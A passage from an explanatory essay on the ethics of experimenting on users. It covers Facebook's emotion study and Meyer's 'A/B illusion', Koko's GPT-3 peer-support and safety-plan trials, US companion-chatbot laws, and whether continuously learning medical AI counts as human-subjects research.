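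Gansler said that his office would review the allegations and wanted to meet the companies, and noted that they had already stopped the experiments. His powers were limited anyway. Under the 2005 text in Justia's *Maryland Health*, the attorney general can seek an injunction to prevent unlawful research, but not if a federal agency has decided that an investigation isn't warranted. The state doesn't appear to have taken any public action against either company, so Grimmelmann's reading of the law remains untested in court.

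### Meyer's reply: compared to what?

Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist and legal scholar, thinks much of the anger at Facebook rested on a mistake. In *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015), she named it the "A/B illusion": people are more suspicious of a company that randomly assigns users to A or B than of one that gives everyone A without testing it.

Meyer (2015), in *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion*, explains the idea with an example that she and the psychologist Christopher Chabris had used in the newspaper. The head of a company worries that employees aren't saving enough for retirement. She suspects they would save more if the yearly letter about the savings plan told them what colleagues their age were saving. Nobody would object if she sent everyone the old letter or everyone the new one. Meyer asks why anyone should object if she instead sends each letter to a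 random half of the staff to find out which works better.

Suppose the company has 10,000 employees, and the new letter is equally likely to raise everyone's savings by $200 a year or lower them by that amount. If the company sends it to everyone for five years, the staff either gain or lose $10 million in total. The company might never learn which, because wages and prices also affect how much people save. If it instead tries the letter on half the staff for one year and then gives everyone the better version for the other four, the staff gain $9 million if the letter works and lose $1 million if it doesn't. On average, testing first leaves them $4 million better off.

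This benefit depends on the company being unsure whether the letter will work. If it believes the letter is 90% likely to backfire, the expected gain from the test falls to zero, because the 10% chance of gaining $9 million is offset by the 90% chance of losing $1 million. The test would then expose 5,000 people to a likely loss with no expected benefit.

Meyer defends only corporate experiments that carry low risk, measure the effects of a practice on the people subject to it, and would give useless results if people knew about them in advance. She does not consider inconvenience a good enough reason to skip consent, and she does not defend companies that use their customers to answer an unrelated scientific question. The law professor Ryan Calo had objected that firms sometimes experiment to extract more money from people, and Meyer replied that her conditions already exclude such tests.

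Facebook meets some of these conditions better than its critics acknowledged. Before 2012, academics disagreed about how the News Feed affected people. Some thought that friends' happy posts made users feel worse about their own lives, while others thought that gloomy posts brought users down. These theories predict opposite effects from removing happy posts, so the researchers weren't simply trying to make people sad. Only Facebook could run an experiment large enough to settle the matter. Meyer suggests that Facebook would have been irresponsible to ignore evidence that its product might be harming people.

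Meyer's argument is a strong one for Facebook studying its feed, but a weaker one for this particular study. It assumes that both versions being compared would be acceptable for everyone. Facebook's ordinary ranking meets that condition, since it already left out most posts. But there is no sign that Facebook was considering a permanent feed that dropped up to 90% of friends' happy news, and users would probably have hated one. The researchers built that version to learn from it. Their aims were also mixed, as the paper describes the experiment both as a test of whether emotional posts are more engaging, which is a commercial question, and as a contribution to the theory of emotional contagion.

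The experiment had a larger effect on how much people wrote, which matters commercially, than on the emotions they expressed. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote 3.3% fewer words, while those who saw fewer negative posts wrote only 0.3% fewer. A company that wanted people to post more could use that result to show them more positive posts, whether or not this was good for them. The users who supplied the data might not share the company's aim.

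OkCupid's false scores fail the first step of Meyer's test. It would be wrong for a dating site to tell all its badly matched users that they were nearly perfect for each other, so OkCupid can't argue that it could have shown either version to everyone. A better defense is that the lie was brief, few people could have suffered much from it, and OkCupid corrected it. But this defense depends on the size of the harm, which an outsider should probably have checked before the experiment began.

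A practice can also be forbidden, rather than tested or imposed untested. Meyer's example is a Facebook algorithm designed to swing an election. The right response is to stop Facebook from using it, even though it might be useful to know how well it works. For riskier products, she is open to requiring trials in small groups before a general release, as regulators already do for drugs.

Meyer and Grimmelmann disagree less than their exchanges suggest. Meyer has written that the Facebook and Cornell researchers should have sought IRB review voluntarily and told the participants afterward. If researchers are going to enroll people without asking them, she argues, someone with less at stake should review the plan first. She and Grimmelmann still disagree, mostly about what to compare Facebook with. Grimmelmann compares it with a university laboratory, where the same experiment would have needed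 approval, while Meyer compares it with a Facebook that changes its feed on a hunch and never finds out what happens.

Both comparisons are fair, but they support different conclusions. Meyer's shows that an experiment isn't automatically worse than an ordinary business decision. It doesn't show that a company can decide alone whether its experiment is low-risk, and she doesn't claim that it does. She also thinks that a company that finds something important in a test and chooses not to change its practice may have a duty to tell users what it found. That duty would be fairly strong for companies that test chatbots, because their users can't see how other versions would have answered.

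### Do people dislike experiments, or what they test?

The A/B illusion is partly a claim about psychology, and researchers have tested it. *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants, using scenarios from nine domains, including health care, self-driving car design and poverty reduction.

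In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow safety precautions when they insert a tube into a patient's vein. Some participants read that the director would print the precautions on every doctor's badge, and others read that the director would hang them on a poster in every procedure room. A third group read that the director would randomly assign patients to a doctor with the badge or a room with the poster, then keep whichever saved more lives. Participants often rated the experiment as less appropriate than either policy alone, although it consisted only of using both policies and comparing the results.

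Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2020) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Critical Condition*, finding that people disliked an experiment no more than they disliked its worst condition. In six studies, participants judged either a change in a company's policy or an experiment that tested the change. When people found all the policies acceptable, they also accepted the experiment, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes or a lack of consent. When they found a policy unacceptable, they objected somewhat less to an experiment that included it than to the policy itself.

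The two findings can both be true if different people dislike different policies. Suppose half the participants rate the badge 5 out of 5 and the poster 3, while the other half do the reverse. Both policies then average 4. If everyone judges the experiment by the policy they like less, they all give it a 3. The experiment scores a point below either policy's average, although nobody rates it lower than the policy they like less. Each participant in the hospital study saw only one version of the story, so averages alone couldn't rule this out.

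To rule out the possibility that people object to an experiment only because they dislike one of the policies it compares, researchers have to ask the same person about both policies and the experiment. *Objecting to Experiments Even While Approving of the Policies or Treatments They Compare* (Heck, Chabris and colleagues, 2020) reports five further studies that did this, with 1,955 participants. Many people disapproved of an experiment even when they approved of both policies. Aversion to experiments themselves therefore seems to be real for some people in some situations, but it may not be common. Mazar, Elbaek and Mitkidis (2023) titled their replication *Experiment Aversion Does Not Appear to Generalize*.

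These studies affect how much weight to give the outrage of 2014. If people recoil from the word "experiment", their anger is weak evidence that Facebook did wrong. If they judge an experiment by its worst condition, the anger was probably about something specific, such as a company hiding friends' good news from users. A survey soon after the controversy fits either explanation. Stuart Schechter and Cristian Bravo-Lillo asked people whether they would want someone they cared about to be in the Facebook experiment, and 57% of those who had heard of it said no.

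Public opinion can't determine whether a test is ethical, because people can accept a harmful test whose risks they don't understand or reject a harmless one that sounds sinister. But their reactions are useful for deciding when to ask for consent. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication*, a guide for health researchers, describes ordinary A/B tests of messages as usually minimal-risk. For sensitive topics, or tests that people might consider deceptive or manipulative, it recommends using a platform that the researchers control, where they can ask for consent or explain the test afterward.

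### Facebook reviews itself

Almost nobody had to approve Facebook's emotion experiment before it ran. Andrew Ledvina, a former member of the company's data science team, wrote in 2014 that no review board examined decisions to run experiments for internal purposes. After an experiment, he wrote, a team that wanted to publish its results had to negotiate with the public relations and legal departments.

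Facebook said it had already improved its review of research by the time the controversy broke. It told the *Wall Street Journal* that a panel drawn from 50 internal experts, in fields such as privacy and data security, reviewed research beyond routine product testing. In October 2014 its chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, announced further changes, including closer review of studies on deeply personal subjects such as emotions, and research ethics training for new staff.

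The fullest public account of Facebook's review process is *Evolving the IRB*, by two of its employees, Molly Jackman and Lauri Kanerva (2016). A manager with research training looks at each proposal first and can approve simple ones. More sensitive proposals go to a group of employees with expertise in areas such as law, ethics, policy and the subject of the study. The group considers whether the research would benefit society or Facebook's users, what harm it might do, whether it fits what people expect of the company, and how it would protect their information.

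These are sensible questions, and a group inside the company has some advantages over an outside board because its members understand the product, can see confidential plans and can answer quickly. If they had been asked about the emotion experiment, they might well have noticed that people don't expect Facebook to hide their friends' good news from them for a psychology study.

The main weakness is that everyone in the group works for Facebook. Meyer considers the requirement for an outside member one of the best features of the federal IRB system, because researchers and their colleagues can't be fully objective about their own projects, however decent they are. She thinks companies could include outsiders and still protect their secrets. The DETOUR bill in Congress later proposed independent boards for large online platforms.

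The other weakness is the exception for routine product testing, since a company can describe almost any A/B test that way. An experiment on users' emotions would go to the group if Facebook's researchers called it a study of emotions, but perhaps not if a product team called it a test of a new ranking formula. The group's deliberations are private, so outsiders can't easily check how Facebook applies the distinction or how often the group has changed or refused a study. Under the Maryland law that Grimmelmann invoked, a review board would have to show its minutes to anyone who asked.

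## Koko and AI-written replies to people seeking emotional support

Koko is a nonprofit that runs a free peer-support service through messaging apps such as Discord and Telegram. People use it because they are struggling, whereas most people in Facebook's experiment had only opened the site to see what their friends were doing. In October 2022, Koko let users answer each other with drafts from GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that preceded ChatGPT. When co-founder Rob Morris described the test on Twitter on January 6, 2023, critics accused Koko of experimenting on vulnerable people without their consent.

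### What Koko tested

On Koko, someone who wants help writes to a bot, which asks about the problem and the person's most negative thought about it. Koko passes the post anonymously to another user, who writes a short reply. Koko also invites people waiting for a reply to help someone else. As a result, many helpers have no training and have just asked for help themselves.

During the test, helpers could get a complete draft from Koko Bot and then send, edit or reject it. According to Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023), Morris reported that Koko had supported about 4,000 people this way and that AI had a part in more than 30,000 messages. Recipients rated the AI-assisted messages significantly higher than those people wrote alone, and response times fell by half, to well under a minute.

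"Significantly" has its statistical meaning here (p < .001), which doesn't measure the size of the difference. If recipients rated 30,000 messages of each kind, and the ratings had a standard deviation of one point, a difference of less than 0.03 points could reach that level of significance. Helpers also chose when to use an AI draft, so they may have used one more often for posts that were easy to answer.

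Koko stopped the test after a few days. Morris said in Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users* that it "felt kind of sterile", because the drafts were well written but formulaic.

### Two accounts of who knew

Morris had originally explained the failure differently, tweeting that it came when people "learned the messages were co-created by a machine". Most readers took this to mean that recipients had believed a person was writing to them and felt let down when they found out otherwise. Edwards pointed out in *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment* that Koko had promised on its Discord server to connect them with "real people who truly get you".

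After the backlash, Morris said that recipients had known all along, because Koko introduced them to its bot when they joined and each AI-assisted message carried the note "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". He told Gizmodo that the "people" in the tweet were himself and his team. Koko's *Can harnessing AI help improve well being* (2023) also maintains that recipients saw the note every time.

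If the later account is right, Koko didn't hide the bot, but the test also doesn't support its most quoted finding, that users turn against AI messages once they learn AI wrote them. In that account, users rated labeled messages highly, and Koko's staff found them hollow.

The label may not have told people much, though. Koko Bot already suggested simple openings such as "I've been there", so a recipient could reasonably have thought the helper had tapped one of those. Graber-Stiehl reported in a 2023 feature for *Nature* that each draft shown to helpers began with a disclaimer, "I'm just a robot", but that helpers didn't know GPT-3 had written it. Both groups knew a bot was involved, but probably didn't know that Koko was testing a new kind of bot on them.

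### Would a university have called it exempt?

Morris argued that the test was exempt from informed consent. Koko didn't need an exemption, since nothing indicates that a federal agency funded the test. Edwards's article initially implied that such an experiment was illegal, but later carried a correction. But Morris also told Vice that a university study of this kind would have been "exempt", a claim that can be checked against the Common Rule.

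Morris gave several reasons for calling the test exempt, one of which was that Koko didn't plan to publish. But a plan not to publish bears on whether the test was research at all, and exempt studies are research. If Koko only wanted to decide whether to keep a feature, the test wasn't research and needed no exemption. The plan is some evidence that Koko wasn't seeking generalizable knowledge, but within three months Morris was telling the public what the test had taught him about simulated empathy.

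If the test was research, the closest exemption is the one for benign behavioral interventions. Morris's point that Koko collected no names, email addresses or phone numbers helps with the exemption's privacy condition, but not with the others. The exemption covers only research with adults, which probably rules it out here. New Scientist's *Mental health service criticised for experiment with AI chatbot* (2023) reported that, by Koko's own account, most of the more than 2 million people who had used its services were adolescents. To qualify, Koko would have had to keep minors out of the test. Otherwise it would have faced the separate federal rules on research with children, which include requirements for parental permission.

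Morris also said that everyone consents when they join the service. The federal advisory committee's guidance on this exemption, published by HHS (2017), sets fairly loose requirements for the form of consent. It may be enough to tell people that researchers will collect data while they do a computer task. But people must agree beforehand, so a note attached to an AI-written message comes too late.

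Under the same guidance, some studies don't qualify for exemption because of how they might make people feel. In one example, students agree to take part in a simulated dating app and to be misled about some of the study's methods, and a member of the research team then rejects them. The study isn't exempt because many of the students would feel ashamed or humiliated. People who confide their worst thought and get a sympathetic reply written by a machine might feel something similar. Morris himself called simulated empathy "weird, empty".

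So the test as Koko ran it probably wasn't exempt, but a board might still have approved it. Koko tested one feature for a few days, which is much easier to review than a model that changes every five hours. A board could have asked Koko to limit the test to adults, tell helpers what was writing the drafts, and turn the drafts off for any post that suggested a risk of suicide.

### A randomized test on young people at risk

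Two months before the GPT-3 test, Koko ran another experiment, which drew less attention although the participants were in greater danger. In August and September 2022, it looked for social media users aged 18 to 25 whose posts contained at least one of over a thousand words and phrases suggesting a risk of self-harm. Partner platforms directed these users to Koko's chatbot, which showed them a privacy policy and terms of service. The terms mentioned that Koko might use their data for research.

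The chatbot asked people what they were struggling with. If someone's answer indicated a risk, Koko randomly assigned them to one of two groups. The control group got a crisis hotline number. The other group got a one-minute exercise, a scripted questionnaire with a cat animation that asked about triggers, ways of coping and people to call. The exercise turned the answers into a safety plan, which also explained how to reach a hotline, and no language model wrote any of this material.

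The study had 374 participants. Those who did the exercise reported a larger drop in hopelessness ten minutes later, and they were more than twice as likely to report using the resources they had received. Morris wrote up the results with Jessica Schleider, a psychologist at Stony Brook University.

This was research by any ordinary standard. It also looks like what the Common Rule calls a clinical trial, which HHS's text defines as a study that assigns human subjects to interventions to evaluate the effects on health-related outcomes, including behavioral ones. Yet Stony Brook's IRB office determined it was "not human subjects research". Schleider explained that Koko's staff had designed the study and collected the data, and that her team had only analyzed de-identified records.

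Federal guidance gives the university some support. HHS's *Engagement of Institutions in Human Subjects Research* generally counts an institution as engaged in a study if its staff intervene or interact with the subjects, obtain identifiable private information about them, or obtain their consent. Writing a paper about the study isn't enough. But the guidance assumes that some other institution is engaged, because at least one must be in any non-exempt study that HHS funds. It also treats a university that receives an HHS grant for a study as engaged even if another organization does all the work with people. Stony Brook would have had to get the whole trial reviewed if it had received a federal grant for it. It had no such grant, so the office looked only at the university's share, much as Cornell's board had done with Facebook, and apparently nobody outside Koko had to judge the rest.

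The bioethicist Arthur Caplan called the experiment "inexcusable" because it tried an unproven intervention on people who might be suicidal. Other critics doubted that the records were anonymous, since participants had given their age, gender identity and sexual identity.

### What distress changes

The definition of minimal risk compares a study's risks with those of daily life, but a suicidal person's daily life is dangerous. If that person's life were the baseline, researchers could add more risk for the people least able to bear it. It makes more sense to use a healthy person's daily life as the baseline, and to count only the risk that the study adds.

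By that measure, the safety-plan study may have been the safer of the two, despite who its participants were. Both groups got information about a hotline, so the main added risk was that the exercise would put someone off. In the GPT-3 test, the risk was a bad reply. Human helpers were supposed to catch those, but they were untrained and typically answered in under a minute, which left little time to read a post, judge a draft and rewrite it. A dismissive reply on Koko could persuade someone not to ask for help again, which is a more serious harm than the few minutes a programmer loses to a poor suggestion in Cursor.

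Distress also weakens consent, although it doesn't make consent impossible. Few people read terms of service even when they are calm, and Koko's participants saw them just after posting about self-harm. Morris replied that another consent screen would have driven many people away from help. This is a better argument than most companies have for skipping consent, because the harm would fall on participants rather than researchers. But Koko could have given everyone the hotline number first and then asked, in a sentence or two, whether they wanted to try a new exercise as part of a study. Anyone who said no would still have had the usual help.

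Another issue is the duty to follow up with participants. The study's published results stop at ten minutes. Eric Perakslis of the Duke Clinical Research Institute asked whether any participants had later died by suicide. Morris said Koko had looked at longer-term effects, and that social media platforms do no follow-up at all. John Draper, a former director of the national crisis lifeline, thought researchers should keep checking on participants who agree to it until those participants have reached help.

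A service that keeps no names or phone numbers protects people's privacy and can more easily qualify for an exemption, but it can't send help to someone who stops replying. It can still send messages, and the exercise asked participants to promise to check their notifications the next day.

Even good follow-up might not have revealed harm in a study this small. Suppose 2% of the control group would seriously hurt themselves within a month, and the exercise doubled that rate. With 187 people in each group, Koko would expect about four cases in the control group and seven or eight in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Follow-up would mainly have helped the participants, by giving Koko a chance to notice who was getting worse.

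### The case for testing anyway

Existing crisis services don't reach most of the people they are meant for. *Mental health crises and help seeking among US adults in 2024*, a survey study, found that 8.9% of adults, and 15.1% of those aged 18 to 29, had had a mental health crisis in the past year. Of the people in crisis, 72.6% sought help, and 17.5% of those who sought help contacted 988, the national crisis line. That is about 13% of everyone in crisis. The government has spent billions on the line, according to MindSite News' *Are We Reaching People in Crisis* (2026).

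The control condition in Koko's trial was a hotline number, which most people in crisis don't use. If a one-minute exercise gets more of them to seek help, not testing it also harms people. Koko had worked on this problem with academics before. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock evaluated an earlier automated tool for getting Koko's users to crisis services in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment*. Meyer's argument about Facebook applies well to the safety-plan study, since Koko could acceptably have offered either version to everyone.

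It applies less well to the GPT-3 drafts, which had no comparable track record. The linguist Emily Bender told Vice that such experiments need ethics review before they start. She also objected to justifying them by a shortage of counselors, arguing that the answer is to pay for more counselors and that plausible text from a language model is a shortcut. She may be right about funding, but people in distress now talk to chatbots whether or not anyone has tested the chatbots for that use. In Brown University's *New study* (2025), licensed psychologists reviewed simulated counseling chats based on real chatbot responses and found many ethical violations, including too much validation of users' beliefs.

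There is reason to run more trials, with consent and published results. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, told Gizmodo that failed experiments in digital mental health tend to go unpublished, so other companies can't learn from them. Koko co-founder Rob Morris was at least unusually open about a test he considered a failure. After the criticism, Koko said its clinical advisory board would discuss IRB approval for future work.

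### What states now require

Since then, and after the harm linked to GPT-4o, US states have begun to regulate chatbots that people use for company or emotional support. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counted twelve states with companion chatbot laws by the middle of 2026. Most of the requirements concern disclosure and what the chatbot does in a crisis:

- **California** (SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026) requires disclosures and safety protocols, such as connecting users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*.
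- **Tennessee** (SB 1580, in force since July 1, 2026) bans AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals.
- **Washington** (HB 2225, from January 1, 2027) requires companion chatbots to disclose that they aren't human.
- **Oregon** (SB 1546, from the same date) requires disclosure, detection of suicidal thoughts and annual filings. Users can sue for $1,000 per violation, as Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) notes.

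These laws might not have changed much at Koko. Its helpers were people, so the service may not count as a companion chatbot. It told users they would not be talking to therapists, and it labeled its messages. None of the main provisions would require a company to get users' consent before an experiment or have an outsider review the plan. A company that discloses its chatbot is an AI and refers suicidal users to a hotline could still give half its users a warmer version of the chatbot to test the effect.

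## Medical AI that keeps learning, and the argument that it is research

A company can test a new chatbot on distressed people without asking a regulator, but it generally needs the FDA's permission to sell software that reads lung scans for signs of disease. Most medical AI on the market is locked, meaning its weights stay fixed after authorization and the same scan always produces the same result. An adaptive system would keep learning from the patients it serves. It might adjust to one person's heart rhythm over many years, or to the kinds of patients at a particular hospital.

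Ethicists writing about adaptive systems used to focus on the "update problem", in which a regulator approves one version and patients later get another. Sparrow, Hatherley, Oakley and Bain (2024) argued in the *American Journal of Bioethics* that learning from patients after launch is itself medical research, and that the patients are research subjects. If they are right, deploying a product can be research on its users even if nobody runs an A/B test or publishes a paper.

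### Why learning from patients might be research

Sparrow and colleagues hold that training a medical model on patients' data is research, a view they share with the bioethicist Melissa McCradden and her coauthors. An adaptive system does essentially the same thing after launch, gathering data and using it to adjust its weights. If this was research during development, Sparrow and colleagues see no reason why it should stop being research when a hospital starts using the system.

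This works better as a moral argument than as a reading of US law. A university team that trains a model on old records without identifiers often isn't doing human subjects research, so a lawyer could agree that the two processes are the same and conclude that neither needs review. But they aren't quite the same, because each update after launch changes the advice doctors get about real patients. That makes live learning look more like an intervention than the original training did.

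Sparrow and colleagues then argue that the learning benefits later patients rather than the one being scanned. The system reads today's scan with today's weights. The scan may improve next month's weights, but the patient would have done just as well with a system that didn't learn from it. The Belmont Report counts an activity as practice only if its sole purpose is the good of the individual patient, so learning for the sake of later patients doesn't qualify.

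That is true of each patient, but not of all of them together. Suppose 10,000 people use a system in turn, and each person's data lowers the risk of misdiagnosis by one in 10 million for everyone who comes later. The last patient's risk is 0.1 percentage points lower because of the 9,999 before them, and over the whole series the learning prevents about five misdiagnoses. Any one patient could refuse to contribute and lose nothing, but if everyone refused, those five misdiagnoses would happen. Each patient therefore has a stake in whether the system learns from other patients.

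For the learning to count as research, it must also produce generalizable knowledge and not only a better product. Sparrow and colleagues argue that the model's weights contain such knowledge, because they hold information about the world that applies to new patients, even if no human can read it there. They point out that people who demand "explainable" AI already assume that the model contains some knowledge to explain. They also think that the learning tests hypotheses, though they admit it can be hard to say which ones.

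This is probably the most doubtful part of the argument. The Belmont Report's examples of generalizable knowledge are things that other scientists can examine and build on, whereas the weights of a manufacturer's model are usually secret, and doctors learn little about lung disease from them. But a model that predicts which people outside its training data will get sick has captured something about human bodies, so its weights are more plausibly knowledge about people than a coding assistant's are.

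Finally, the patient enters a relationship with people who have no part in their care. A doctor is supposed to put the patient first, but a developer wants a better model and profits from having one. Sparrow and colleagues describe several ways in which these interests could diverge:

- The developer might encourage doctors to use the system on people who don't need it, especially people with rare conditions, whose data is particularly valuable.
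- It might keep other patients off the system because learning from them would make the model worse, even if the system would help them.
- Hospitals might order extra tests or visits to supply training data, which costs patients time and money and can turn up harmless abnormalities that lead to risky follow-up.
- They would also have to store more data, which increases the risk to privacy.

These are predictions, and Sparrow and colleagues call the worry about extra tests "somewhat speculative". With so few adaptive systems in use, there is little evidence for or against them. But their case doesn't depend on risk alone, because they think people whose doctor is also serving someone else's project need protection even if the project is safe.

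They make one exception. An implant that predicts epileptic seizures might learn only from the person who has it, to serve that person better. This would be practice, or perhaps quality improvement, because nobody is looking for knowledge about anyone else. The exception no longer applies if the manufacturer also uses what the implant has learned to improve other people's devices.

### Quality improvement and surgical innovation

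A manufacturer of medical AI that keeps learning would have good reason to call that learning "quality improvement", because in many institutions this label lets staff avoid research review. Quality improvement is one of the names hospitals already use for activities that fall between research and practice, and it means using data to make immediate, positive changes to care in a particular setting. For example, a hospital might find that patients wait too long for antibiotics, change its procedure and measure the wait again.

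Whether a project counts as research or quality improvement depends on where the hospital intends to apply what it learns. If it trains a model on its own patients to predict readmissions, and uses the model only for its own discharge planning, the project looks like quality improvement. If the developer uses the same data to improve a model that it sells to 200 other hospitals, the work is no longer specific to one setting. The patients' experience could be identical in both cases. An earlier dispute over a Michigan hospital project showed that the choice of label can have serious consequences.

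Sparrow and colleagues accept that quality improvement is a more plausible description of a system that learns only at one site. They still resist that description, because the system could learn something false and because the developer's relationship with the patients differs from a doctor's. Their position seems too strict for low-risk systems. A hospital that revises its antibiotic procedure can also make a mistake, and the consultant it hires has commercial interests too.

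The comparison with surgical innovation is weaker. Surgeons sometimes try a new technique without treating it as a study, on the grounds that they hope it will help the patient. Randomized trials in surgery are also difficult, since the control group may need a sham operation and few patients may be available. Neither reason applies to adaptive systems, because learning from a patient's data usually offers that patient no clear advantage over a locked system, and a trial comparing the two doesn't require surgery.

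### Faden and Kass: judge the risk, not the label

Ruth Faden, Nancy Kass and colleagues argued in 2013 that whether a learning activity needs outside ethical oversight should depend on its risks, burdens and benefits to patients, not on whether someone calls it research. They were writing about learning health systems, in which hospitals continually study their own care and use the results to improve it. They define a learning activity as one that delivers care or uses individuals' health information, and that aims to find out how to improve care or make it more efficient.

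The label "research" can direct scrutiny to the less dangerous activity. Suppose a hospital wants to compare morning and evening doses of a common blood pressure pill by assigning patients at random. If it intends to publish, it needs review by a board and perhaps a long consent form. If the same hospital cuts its night nursing staff by a fifth to save money, no research board reviews the plan, though the patients probably face more danger. Faden and Kass would scrutinize the staffing cut more closely than the dosing study.

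Their framework also gives patients some responsibility to contribute to learning, since today's patients benefit from what hospitals learned from earlier ones. This directly answers the point that a patient would do just as well with a locked model. In the example of the 10,000 patients, someone who refuses to contribute still benefits from the reduction in risk that other people's data made possible.

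Sparrow and colleagues reply that a new name wouldn't remove the problems. Several ethicists think even learning activities should follow something like a research protocol when they put extra burdens on patients. Sparrow and colleagues also cite Howard Brody and Franklin Miller's argument that the distinction between research and practice still matters in a learning health system, because it protects patients from exploitation by people whose aims differ from their doctor's.

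The two sides would probably agree that most dangerous systems, such as an adaptive program that sets radiation doses, need careful independent review. They would disagree more about low-risk systems, such as a program that learns which patients tend to miss appointments. Sparrow and colleagues would start by calling it research and let a board decide how much protection to waive, while Faden and Kass would start with the low risk and might not require a board at all. The weakness in Faden and Kass's approach is that somebody has to judge the risk first, and a manufacturer shouldn't be the only one to do it.

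### How an update can leave some patients worse off

Adaptive systems don't necessarily improve as they learn, and an update that improves results on average can still harm some patients. In their 2022 tutorial, *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, Hatherley and Sparrow explained that if each hospital's copy learns from its own patients, the copies drift apart, and the same scan may get different results at different hospitals. One solution is federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared model but keep their own records. Commonly, each hospital trains its own copy, and a central server averages the copies, giving more weight to hospitals with more patients.

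Suppose the whole model is one number, a cutoff on a blood test that runs from 0 to 20, with patients spread evenly across the range. At a large hospital with 900 patients, people with results above 10 have the disease. At a small hospital with 100 patients from a different population, people with results above 6 have it. The approved model uses a cutoff of 8 at both. Each hospital then learns its own correct cutoff, and the server takes the weighted average:

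new cutoff = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6

| | Large hospital: false alarms | Small hospital: missed cases | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff of 8 | 90 of 900 | 10 of 100 | 100 |
| Cutoff of 9.6 | 18 of 900 | 18 of 100 | 36 |

The update removes almost two-thirds of the errors overall, but the small hospital now misses 18 sick patients instead of 10, and data from its own patients helped train the new version. Anyone who looks only at overall accuracy will approve of the update. Separate cutoffs of 10 and 6 would remove every error, but the developer and the regulator would then have to monitor two versions, and with 200 hospitals they might have to monitor 200.

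Other failures can affect everyone. In catastrophic forgetting, a model overwrites what it learned earlier as it learns from new data, and its performance can suddenly collapse. A model can also learn a real pattern that is dangerous to act on. Hatherley and Sparrow recount a case in which a model classified pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. The usual explanation is that hospitals had given these patients more intensive care, which kept more of them alive.

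An adaptive system could create this kind of false reassurance by itself. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* warns that few developers account for how a model's predictions change treatment, and so change the data it later learns from. Suppose 20 of every 100 patients with a certain pattern die under ordinary care, but only 5 die if doctors treat them aggressively. The system flags the pattern, the doctors treat these patients aggressively, and the system learns that 5% of them die. If it flags only patients whose risk is above 10%, it will stop flagging them, and deaths will rise again.

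Doctors also have to adjust to a system that keeps changing, which creates a risk even if every update is an improvement. If they learned to distrust the system in January and it improved in March, they may ignore a correct warning in April.

### What would follow for boards, consent and pooled learning

If live learning is research, an ethics board should review it before a hospital uses the system. Sparrow and colleagues also think that patients would normally need to give written consent. Hospitals often use diagnostic software without a formal consent procedure, so this would be a large change, and the cost might make some systems uneconomic. They concede that a board could waive consent, accept oral consent, or treat agreement to using the system as agreement to the research. They don't think a general rule is possible yet and would let boards decide case by case.

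Sparrow and colleagues are stricter about pooled learning. Many ethicists accept that research subjects often get no benefit from a study, but the patients at the small hospital would be taking on risks to help build a system that serves people like them worse than before. Sparrow and colleagues regard this as using people merely as a means, and conclude that treating live learning as research would severely limit pooled systems.

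However, the small hospital's patients are harmed by receiving the update, not by contributing to it. A developer could learn from both hospitals but keep the old cutoff at the small one. The developer would again have to maintain several versions, but this would avoid most of the injustice. A board could require, as a condition of approval, that no site receive an update that performs worse there.

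Sparrow and colleagues discuss four alternatives to having every device learn under a research protocol forever. Developers could give up continuous learning, or keep it only for devices that learn for a single patient. Regulators could create an exemption, which Sparrow and colleagues consider unprincipled. Or developers could let a limited group of devices learn, treat that as research with all its protections, and then give the results to everyone else. This last option looks the most practical, since it would limit the number of patients at risk and the number of consent forms. But it would slow the learning, and the device would still change for everyone after regulatory approval.

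### The replies, and the comparison with trainee doctors

The journal published several commentaries on the article. Aquino and Carter (2024), in *Adaptive Medical Machine Learning Models Should Not Be Classified as Perpetual Research*, rejected the label but agreed that such systems need new regulatory solutions. Carter had commented on drafts of the original article. Andreas Kuersten replied in *Prudently Evaluating Medical Adaptive Machine Learning Systems*, and the physician Matthew DeCamp replied in *Adaptive Machine Learning as Research: Does the Cure Fit the Disease?* (2024).

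IRB review of medical AI that keeps learning would address the conflict of interest better than the technical risk. Boards are used to judging whether a hospital is ordering unnecessary tests, whether patients understand what they are agreeing to, and whether a researcher has a reason to enroll the wrong people. They are much less able to notice that a model has lost its ability to recognize a rare tumor nine months after approval. Detecting and fixing that takes engineers who check the model's performance continually, and the power to restore an earlier version.

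Anthony Weiss, the chief medical officer of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, proposed a different model of oversight, which Mitchell (2024) summarizes in *How Should We Regulate Adaptive Machine Learning Systems In Medicine*. Weiss would treat an adaptive system as "another form of learning healthcare provider" and supervise it as senior doctors supervise trainees. A new trainee might need approval for every decision and later handle routine cases alone. A system could gain independence in the same way, and lose it after a month of poor performance.

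Treating a medical AI like a trainee would keep it under supervision after approval. But learning a new task can make an AI worse at an old one, such as reading X-rays, which rarely happens to a trainee. A trainee can also usually explain a strange decision, while an AI may not be able to. A trainee works in one hospital at a time, whereas one update to an AI can change the advice in hundreds of hospitals overnight. Supervisors may also relax too soon, because people tend to stop checking a machine that is usually right.

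The comparison also creates a difficulty for Sparrow and colleagues. Trainee doctors learn from patients who would often do as well with an experienced doctor. What they learn applies to strangers and mostly benefits later patients. If those features made something research, medical training would be research too, yet nobody sends it to a review board.

The best reply is probably that a trainee and the supervising doctor both owe a duty to their patient, and can lose their licenses for neglecting it, whereas the developer of an adaptive system has no such relationship with the patient. If so, the argument depends mostly on the developer's conflicting interest, and much less on the nature of machine learning or the knowledge in the weights.

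### How the FDA handles updates

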